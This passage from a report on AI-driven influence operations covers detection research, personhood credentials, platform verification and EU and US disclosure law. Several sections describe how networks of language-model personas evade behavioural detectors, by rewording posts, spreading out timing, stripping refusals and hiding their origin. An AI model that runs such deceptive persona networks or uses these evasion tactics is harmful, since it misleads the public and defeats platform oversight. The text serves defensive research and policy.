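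Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that Twitter had identified, all from before ChatGPT. The best version had an average AUC (another name for AUROC) of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, but results varied widely. It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation, 0.97 on the Cuban one and 0.60 on one from Iran. On another Iranian operation it scored 0.34, meaning it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. The researchers had chosen ordinary accounts that discussed similar subjects at similar times, and on some subjects genuine users may be more alike than the operators are.

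The method also needs a lot of activity from each account. An account needed at least ten posts of the relevant kind and had to use at least ten different items that were also in wider use. Only about half of the operations' accounts qualified, so the comparison left out many personas that posted rarely.

### The fox8 botnet

In 2023, an operator's carelessness exposed to researchers one of the first large networks known to use a language model. The operator's software apparently posted ChatGPT's answers on Twitter without checking them, so ChatGPT's refusals appeared as tweets.

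Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. When they checked 100 of the accounts by hand, 76 seemed to belong to people who were quoting or discussing ChatGPT, so the phrase alone was not enough to identify bots.

Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. The sites shared an IP address and seemingly a design, and were all registered within two days in February 2023. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of them and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrencies and used photographs stolen from real people.

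The fox8 accounts looked fairly normal individually but much stranger as a group. Only about 3% of an average account's tweets linked to the three sites, and Botometer, a program that scores one account at a time, classified almost none of the accounts as bots. But each account followed about 13 others in the network on average, and this number varied much less than it does in real communities. Pairs of fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as pairs of other accounts that had mentioned AI language models.

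The refusal messages were an unreliable clue because an operator can filter them out or use an open-weight model trained not to refuse. They also give a biased picture of what the network was doing. Of 1,205 such tweets, 81% came from requests for harmful content, but a request for a cheerful comment would not have produced a refusal. Menczer wrote in Stuff in 2026 that fox8 was probably "only the tip of the iceberg" because better programmers would not make the same mistake.

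Yang and Menczer also tried averaging a text detector's scores over each account's tweets. This flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts as bots. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious, partly because very short tweets such as "thank you" scored highly.

### Testing detectors without knowing the truth

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which accounts were coordinated. Platforms sometimes publish lists of accounts they have removed, but these lists leave out coordinated accounts the platforms missed. A detector that agrees with such a list may have learned only to reproduce the platform's judgement.

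Few collections of accounts run by language models exist, and detectors' high scores on them can be misleading. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines profile details, text and patterns of activity. The detector writes each account's history as a string of letters, using a different letter for original posts, reposts and replies, and measures how much a compression program can shrink the string. A repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one. The detector was right 98.46% of the time on the fox8 accounts and 97.50% of the time on a second collection, BotSim-24.

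Those scores probably overstate how well detection would work on a new network. The fox8 accounts all came from one operation with one main subject, and researchers had collected the human comparison accounts years earlier. A program could separate the two groups by subject or date without learning anything general about language models. The accounts in BotSim-24 come from a simulation.

Because reliable examples are scarce, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented campaigns to their real Telegram data. They had Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, write posts for groups of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Each channel had ten ordinary posts a day and either one or four posts promoting the campaign's fictional story. None of these posts went onto Telegram. The researchers knew which channels were fake, so they could measure how well five kinds of detector found them. The table gives each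 detector's AUC.

| What the detector looks for | Conditions that suit it | Conditions that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: perfect | Reworded posts: 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | Posts within five minutes: 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over hours: 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Shared links | A common link: perfect | No link: no use |
| Shared words and phrases | Reworded stories with distinctive names: 0.86 to 0.93 | Vague stories without such names: 0.74 to 0.80 |
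| Similar meaning, in English or Russian | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One campaign post a day, with a vague story: 0.87 to 0.94 |

The older detectors worked only against the behaviour they were built to find. Comparing the meaning of posts was much more robust. It found every campaign with four campaign posts a day, including those that mixed languages and those that ran during the war, when there was far more genuine news for campaign posts to blend in with.

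Even the scores for the quiet campaigns overstate how easily an analyst could find the fake channels. An AUC of 0.94 means that an average campaign channel ranks as more suspicious than 94% of genuine ones. But with up to 195 genuine channels, about 12 still ranked above it. An analyst who examined the ten most suspicious channels would find one fake on average. For the harder quiet campaign, in which each channel retold the story in its own voice, the analyst would usually find none.

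These campaigns were simpler than a real operation might be. The fake channels had only two weeks of history, did not respond to events on the platform beyond the day's headlines, and could not change tactics if a detector was catching them. Real operators might also post more varied cover material, which would make them harder to find. On the other hand, the detectors used only public messages, while a platform also has other evidence.

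The researchers also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where language models played the genuine channels too. Every detector failed there. The simulated channels wrote such similar posts that their typical score for similarity of meaning was about 40 times that of the real ones. A detector that does badly in such a simulation may therefore work well on real people, and researchers need to check how varied their simulated users are before trusting the test.

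In Orlando and colleagues' smaller simulation, the operators stood out. They scored about 0.3 for overlap in what they reposted, against 0.11 for ordinary agents, and about 0.9 for the similarity of their posts, against about 0.6. But the operators had no instructions to hide, so the gap shows what a detector could find in an operation that isn't trying to avoid detection.

Researchers have also begun to study discussion sites where every participant is openly an AI agent. *MoltGraph* (2026) is a dataset from one such site, Moltbook. A small share of the agents there accounted for much of the activity, and many episodes of coordination lasted less than a day. A detector that needs weeks of history would therefore detect many episodes only after they had ended.

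### What each observer can see

Most of the research above uses public posts, which are only part of the evidence.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Social media platform | Devices, connections, phone numbers, how and when accounts were created, and all activity on its own service | Requests to a model, and activity on other platforms |
| Provider of a hosted model | Requests, the language they are in, repeated templates and customers' account details | Where the text goes, and text from other models |
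| Outside researcher | Public posts, their timing and links, and sometimes lists of followers | Devices, connections and private messages |

A platform can act against an account before it posts anything. Meta found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be used or sold once they were older and looked more trustworthy. Most were dormant, so a text detector would have had nothing to analyse. Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network renamed several dormant pages at the same moment and then started its campaign. Such simultaneous changes are hard to explain innocently, even though it is ordinary for a single page to change its name.

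Operators try to hide this evidence too. Meta describes an Iranian network that used separate devices for each of its false brands and disguised its internet connections. This takes equipment and discipline, which a language model does not provide.

A model provider may recognise a campaign by its pattern of requests. A single request for an angry comment about a politician could come from a novelist, but a novelist is unlikely to send the same template a hundred times, as the Bangladeshi operator's program did when requesting headlines.

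Outside researchers now have less access to platform data than they did when Yang and Menczer found fox8. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that nobody might be able to repeat their study or look for new botnets in the same way. Menczer wrote in 2026 that researchers no longer had the platform data they needed to detect such operations, and that the US government had cut funding for research on them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could still collect a million messages because Telegram lets software read public channels, but Telegram publishes no lists of networks it has removed. The posts that are available are also scattered across services. Schroeder's *IO Factory* paper adds that some important signals may become clear only after a campaign has unfolded.

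The case of the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that Meta removed in 2026, shows how much investigators can learn by combining these partial views. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the company first investigated social media posts that ChatGPT had written. The users wrote their requests in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. They also disguised their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Many of the posts promoted the institute's website.

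Most of the deception was on that website, and OpenAI's models had not written it. The site claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts, and ranked countries on an index of "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. One page called Germany's former governing parties the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname, which suggested that the English text was a machine translation.

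After OpenAI shared information with Meta, Meta found and removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 pages and 8 Instagram accounts. A purely statistical search might have had little data to use with so few accounts. The operation had about 200 followers on Facebook and about 200 on Instagram, while the related Telegram channels that OpenAI identified generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 each.

Neither company could establish all the facts. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia. If the operators had used a downloaded model for the posts instead of OpenAI's, OpenAI would have had no lead to pass on.

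### Genuine campaigns that look coordinated

Honest campaigners also coordinate, often more openly than influence operators. If a nurses' union emails its members a link about the clinic with some suggested wording, and forty of them post it within an hour, their timing, wording and links would look more suspicious than those of a careful network of simulated participants.

Accounts that act together are not always fake. The largest cluster in Pacheco and colleagues' study of hashtags came from an app called Backfire Trump, which posted calls for stricter gun laws from its users' accounts after fatal shootings. The software correctly found that 404 accounts were acting together, but this did not mean the accounts were fake. News websites' share buttons can also produce identical posts from people who have no connection. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated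 behavior* (2026) adds the examples of viral trends and memes, which spread through emotion or a shared identity without anyone planning it.

Mistakes of this kind affect some groups more than others. For the hardest quiet campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning detector's threshold low enough to find 80% of the fake channels. At that threshold it also flagged 16.6% of the genuine ones, so a search that found 8 fakes would wrongly flag about 32 real channels. It flagged 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Another detector, which compared words and phrases, erred in the opposite direction during the war and flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. These rates could easily change with a larger sample, but a platform could still suppress one side of an argument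 because its members quote the same sources.

A detector can also wrongly flag people whom a campaign has persuaded, such as a resident who sincerely repeats a rumour about the clinic but has no part in the operation that started it. In the simulated Telegram, up to 15 genuine channels began repeating a fake campaign's story in their own words, and many of them then appeared among the detector's false alarms.

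Investigators therefore need separate evidence that the accounts are deceiving people about who runs them. Meta's policy applies only when accounts use false identities as well as coordinate, and a platform can look for false identities in devices and account records. An outside researcher usually cannot, and may only be able to show that a group acted together. *MoltGraph* recommends treating coordination as a warning sign, with software finding coordinated episodes and measuring how much attention they gained before a person examines the evidence. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to tell people promptly when a detector has flagged their accounts, and to give them a way to correct mistakes.

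### Will behavioural detection keep working?

Meta judged in August 2026 that behavioural detection methods "remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". All the networks in its report used AI, and Meta still caught them through their behaviour, technical evidence and links between accounts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms will weaken this kind of detection, because agents that vary their style and timing no longer look suspiciously similar.

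Meta's evidence is good, but it covers only the networks that Meta caught, and Meta learned of the Burke network through OpenAI. Most of those operations used AI to produce content, while people or fixed scripts ran the accounts. Meta described the defenders' advantage as "likely not indefinite". Its judgement therefore does not contradict Schroeder and colleagues, who write about a kind of operation that Meta had hardly encountered. The agent-run campaigns that the New York Times reported a month later are some evidence that Meta's defences can fail, although most of the accounts that IntelEye bought for its agents did not work.

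The Telegram experiments support Schroeder and colleagues on the public evidence. A language model can remove copied wording with almost no effort, and simple scheduling stops accounts from posting in sync. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts were already adjusting their posting intervals and imitating the language of genuine communities. It proposes watching for changes in an account's behaviour over time, which might reveal when somebody has bought the account or switched it to a new purpose.

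An operation can't vary everything, however, because its accounts have to push the same message to be useful. Menczer, a co-author of Schroeder's, argues that this shared objective often leaves patterns in timing, in movement through the network and in how the story develops. In the Telegram data, the campaigns became hard to find only when each channel promoted the story once a day instead of four times. A campaign that posts less often needs more accounts to put out the same number of messages, and platforms are best at policing accounts. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for coordination as the first line of defence. They expect it to make operations more expensive but not to stop them all.

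Detection could also become harder if millions of genuine users let a few similar assistants write their posts, because real discussion could become more uniform and a campaign would stand out less. The simulated Telegram is an extreme example because a single model wrote for every channel. Real users have different opinions and use different models, so the effect on a real platform would be smaller, but nobody has measured it yet.

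A platform could test its defences by letting an independent team run a small, harmless network of agents on its service, then counting how many of the accounts the platform's own investigators found and how quickly. This would measure the networks it misses, which a list of successful removals cannot do. Unlike tests on public posts, it would also include the devices, connections and account records on which Meta's confidence partly rests.

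## Proof of personhood, labels and legal duties

Any detector will miss some networks of simulated participants. Even without knowing which accounts are fake, a platform can limit what those networks achieve by making it hard for one person to open many accounts. Governments can also require people who run AI systems to disclose them, and platforms can stop rewarding fake engagement.

### How a personhood credential works

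*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. The credential relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

1. **Enrolment.** A person applies to an issuer, such as a government or another trusted organisation. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has not already received a credential from it. It might use a passport, a tax number or a biometric scan, and it keeps as little of this information as it can.
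2. **Proof.** When the person opens an account somewhere, their phone sends the service a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the holder has a valid credential. The service learns neither the person's name nor which credential they hold.
3. **Counting.** The service also receives a pseudonym that works only on that service. If the same person comes back for another account, the service recognises the pseudonym and can refuse.
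4. **Renewal.** The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm their identity again from time to time, so a stolen or sold credential does not work forever.

In one common cryptographic design, the phone calculates the pseudonym from a secret number in the credential and the name of the service:

pseudonym = *F*(secret, service)

*F* always gives the same output for the same inputs, but nobody can practically work backwards from the output to the secret. The retired nurse's county forum would receive the same pseudonym each time a given person signed up. Reddit would receive a different pseudonym for that person, and the two sites could not match the pseudonyms even if they pooled their records with the issuer's.

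A person may hold credentials from several issuers, each with its own secret, and a service cannot tell that they belong to one person. If a service accepts *m* issuers and allows *k* accounts per credential, one person can open up to *m* × *k* accounts. A network of *A* accounts therefore needs at least

*A* / (*m* × *k*)

people. With three issuers and two accounts per credential, the 1,000 fake X accounts on the Malaysian election platform would have needed 167 people. The ten comments that reversed the apparent majority in the clinic thread would need only two. Credentials are therefore a much better defence against large networks than against a false consensus in a small local discussion.

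A service can still admit people who have no credential. Adler and colleagues suggest that it could label or promote verified accounts, or let users hide the others. Credentials make bans more effective. The operator in Bangladesh who went through 29 Claude accounts would have run out much sooner if each one had required a credential. Credentials also limit fake accounts that only repost what real people have written. A text detector cannot identify these accounts because they post no machine-written text.

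Adler and colleagues also want people to be able to attach a credential to an AI agent. Other users would then know that a real person was responsible for the agent, without learning that person's identity.

### Rented credentials and willing people

A credential proves that a person opened an account, but that person may let a model write every post. So a credential does nothing against "cyborg" propaganda, in which real people post a model's drafts under their own names. Adler and colleagues accept this limit but argue that one verified account spreading false claims will have less effect without dozens of apparently independent accounts to amplify it.

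People can also sell, lend or lose their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where workers pass the check and hand the account to a machine, to appear wherever a service lets people use a credential without limit. Limiting the number of accounts per credential makes this more expensive. If it cost $20 a month to rent a credential that allows two accounts, a network of 1,000 accounts would cost $10,000 a month. That would deter a hobbyist, but the programme behind the Internet Research Agency had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million.

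The price is hypothetical, and the real one would depend on what sellers risk. If a platform suspends a rented credential, its owner loses access too, which discourages renting it out. Frequent renewal also means that a buyer needs the seller's cooperation again and again. But frequent renewal annoys honest users, and if lost credentials were easy to replace, people could collect several.

### Anonymity, exclusion and the power of issuers

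People who criticise their government online may not trust a promise that nobody can trace them. The cryptography protects only the personhood credential, and websites can still track people through their browsers. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents, and readers might then dismiss their posts as the work of bots.

Adler and colleagues reply that without personhood credentials, websites overwhelmed by fake accounts may demand government identity documents, which reveal far more. Chinese authorities had already proposed a national system linking online activity to legal identities. This is a good argument for replacing identity checks with credentials, but a weaker one for adding credentials to a forum that doesn't ask its members for identification.

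About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Issuers could accept other evidence, and services could make verification optional. But as a "verified person" label becomes more useful, people who want others to believe them will find it harder to go without one.

Issuers would also gain power, since they could decide who receives a credential and perhaps which services may use it. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who do not exist. This matters especially when the issuer is a state that runs influence operations, because it could give these credentials to its own operators. Platforms in other countries could stop accepting that state's credentials, but doing so would also shut out its honest citizens.

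Platforms would gain power too. If a detector wrongly flags a user today, that person can usually open another account, but a ban tied to a credential would be much harder to escape. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, public code and democratic oversight, and they want several issuers so that nobody depends on a single issuer. However, each extra issuer increases *m*, and therefore the number of accounts one person can open.

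Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, a system that scans people's eyes to show that they are unique humans. The paper discloses this connection and states that it does not endorse World ID. Its description of the benefits still deserves the same scrutiny as any proposal from people who may have an interest in it.

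### What platforms have introduced

Reddit has adopted a much weaker check. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, along with human verification for some accounts, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that only accounts showing signs of automation would have to verify, which Huffman expected to be rare. Reddit would start with Face ID or a passkey, a login key stored on a device, and was considering World ID.

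Accounts that fail Reddit's human-verification checks may face restrictions. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman promised that the checks would not reveal a user's real identity to Reddit or their Reddit activity to an outside company, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. As Slashdot notes, some countries' age-verification laws may require government identity documents, which is not Reddit's preferred method.

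Face ID can show that somebody is holding a phone, but not whether that person has other accounts. Adler and colleagues make the same point about hardware security keys, since one person can buy many of them. Reddit's check should therefore make unattended bots harder to run without limiting how many accounts a patient person can verify. It also doesn't stop people from posting machine-written text, which Reddit still allows unless a community's moderators forbid it. The Zurich researchers could probably have passed the check, since they reviewed their models' comments before posting them.

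X introduced paid subscriptions partly because of bots, according to Elon Musk, and has required a unique phone number from people who write Community Notes, the short corrections that users attach to posts. Adler and colleagues object that operators can obtain virtual numbers and cards, and that fees fall hardest on poorer users. Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless suggest symbolic subscription fees, along with verified but anonymous posting. A small fee adds up for an operator with thousands of accounts, though a state could afford the total more easily than many honest users could afford a single fee.

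### What European law requires

Disclosure laws require the people responsible for AI systems to identify those systems as machines. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act divides this duty between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one under their authority. The table summarises the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, except for the rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

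| Who | Duty | Main exception | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system meant to interact with people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI | The fact is obvious to a reasonably attentive person | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible | Standard editing, or little change to the user's material | 2 August 2026 (2 December for systems already on the market) |
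| Deployer publishing text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | A person reviewed it, and someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer of a deepfake | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Lighter duty for evident art, fiction or satire | 2 August 2026 |

Each duty also has an exemption for law enforcement. The later date for marking comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July and gave providers of systems already on the market four extra months to comply with that duty.

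The Act applies to simulated participants. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves as AI. An agent should also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. If the retired nurse from Ohio were an agent posting on a European forum, she would have to say she was an AI and name her operator. Calling herself an "assistant" would not be enough, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

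The duty to identify a bot does not apply when a person properly reviews the model's words and sends them. The rule on public-interest text may still cover such posts, but its scope is uncertain for ordinary comments. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* counts politics and public services as matters of public interest, but also requires the text to be informative to the public. An article on a fake news site clearly qualifies, while a comment such as "Close it, nobody goes on Sundays anyway" is harder to classify.

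An operator who claims the exception for human review must show that someone with relevant knowledge examined the substance, not just the spelling, and that someone accepts legal responsibility for publication. A covert operator could hardly meet the second requirement without revealing who they are.

Likes and shares are another uncertain case. Before the guidelines came out, GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* warned that people could mistake synthetic likes for real opinion, and that it was unclear whether the Act required anyone to label them. Under the final guidelines, an interaction can consist of actions as well as words, but it must involve a genuine exchange with a person, so a network that silently likes its own posts may not count.

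A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the duties to mark and label content. Independent experts drew it up, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Companies that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while others must use different evidence and may receive more requests for information. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, as Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out. The code does not cover the duty to identify an interactive bot.

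### Whom the law can reach

The Act could apply to operators like LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, because it is a business established in the EU and it published machine-written articles about public affairs. If it did the same today without disclosure or real editorial review, regulators could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever limit applied.

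The Act also binds deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will see their content. A Russian operator writing for German voters has the same duty as LKM to label public-interest articles. To enforce it, a regulator has to identify the operator and then collect a fine from someone who may have no property in Europe and may work for the government whose help the regulator would need. Article 50 therefore gives an operator already hiding from Meta little reason to add a label.

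Open-weight models make this problem worse. The European Commission says the transparency duties cover complete AI systems released under open-source licences, but not a model or other component released by itself. Someone who downloads a model and builds persona software around it to deceive people would probably become the provider of a new system, and would then be responsible for making the software disclose that it is AI.

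Private individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label what they publish. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. One example in the guidelines is researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the one in Zurich might therefore be exempt from Article 50, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

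Social media platforms do not become deployers merely by carrying other people's posts. The Commission encourages them to preserve labels and marks, but Article 50 does not require this. Their main duties come from the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms must assess risks and give approved researchers access to data, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*.

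The Act is easiest to enforce against companies such as OpenAI and Google, which have European customers and revenue. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines. These powers could lead companies to routinely mark text from hosted models, though the marks would still be hard to detect in short or rewritten posts.

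If honest companies label their bots and covert operators do not, readers may start to wrongly assume that any unlabelled account is human.

### Disclosure in the United States

California's bot law, passed in 2018, prohibits people from using a bot to deceive someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Clearly disclosing the bot avoids the offence. The law would probably not cover fifty bots posing as neighbours to argue about a clinic's closure, unless the closure were on a ballot. As passed, it defined a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, automated, so it would probably also exclude an account whose owner approved each post.

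There is no comparable federal law. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to make binding rules on AI in campaign material, but confirmed that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The Regulatory Review notes that the ban covers candidates and their agents, but not foreign states or private firms running personas from abroad. Prosecutors pursue foreign bot operations case by case under laws on economic sanctions, money laundering and foreign agents, usually after an operation has been running for some time.

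A broader law would have to comply with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent", and American courts are wary of disclosure rules that discourage people from speaking. A law against undisclosed bots could force real people to prove that they are not bots, even though bots themselves have no right to anonymous speech.

Federal policy has also moved against state rules. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review expects its targets to include bot disclosure laws. In March the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. American platforms therefore face fewer duties at home than in Europe, where regulators can at least demand evidence of how platforms handle manipulation.

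### Sharing evidence and removing rewards

Schroeder and colleagues propose several measures that would not require the operator's cooperation. One is an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could use the reports to support fines or sanctions. An impartial international body would investigate serious cases that cross borders.

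OpenAI and Meta exposed the fake International Burke Institute by sharing what each could see. An observatory could make such exchanges routine and let outsiders check the conclusions. Companies now mostly decide for themselves what to publish. But the observatory would depend on the same companies for data. Schroeder and colleagues want it to receive only narrowly defined information, in a form that protects users' privacy, and to let approved researchers analyse it in a controlled setting.

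Schroeder and colleagues also suggest optional "AI shields" for users. A shield would label posts that a detector rates as likely to come from a swarm, explain why, and let the user hide them or move them down the feed. The user's own device could calculate the scores, so the platform would not learn what each person filters out. The detector would still make errors, but they would do less damage because a wrongly labelled person would stay on the platform. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a swarm could send false reports to get its opponents labelled and its own propaganda approved.

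Discounting suspicious engagement may be more useful, because the platform does not have to reach a verdict on any account. Suppose it estimates a probability *pᵢ* that like number *i* is fake. It can then rank a post by

Σᵢ (1 − *pᵢ*)

instead of by the number of likes. If a post has 40 likes with a 5% chance of being fake and 60 with a 90% chance, its 100 likes count as 38 + 6 = 44. A post with 50 ordinary likes would count as 47.5 and rank higher. Honest campaigners could lose out, however. If the nurses' union asks its members to like a post about the clinic, a detector may give them high scores and discount much of their support.

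Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms apply the same discount when they share revenue with people who post, and pay nothing for content that malicious swarms have spread. This would hurt operators who post for money but have little effect on a government that pays for influence. The discount could still weaken the firms that governments hire. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri's dashboards showed millions of likes and views, and clients would have less reason to pay for likes and views that no longer moved a post up the feed.

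Platforms have a reason to resist, because fake accounts can inflate the audience figures that advertising revenue depends on. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to check published figures on bot traffic. They doubt voluntary measures will be enough and favour requiring platforms to monitor continuously for coordination, with public audits.

They also warn that such requirements, if badly designed, could be "politically weaponized to selectively punish platforms", enforced through biased judgements, or written so that only large centralised companies could comply. Politicians are also a major source of manipulation and may not want rules that apply to their own campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues would have detectors look for coordination and false identities, so that no official has to decide which opinions are true. They would enforce the rules by removing platforms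 that do not comply from advertising markets or app stores.

That only partly reduces the danger. Someone still has to decide whether a platform has complied, and a government could press Apple or Google to remove an app that its critics use. It could also claim that a real protest was coordinated, as some accounts did in 2017 when they accused Polish demonstrators of astroturfing. Public audits would make such abuse easier to expose, provided the auditors do not answer to the same government.
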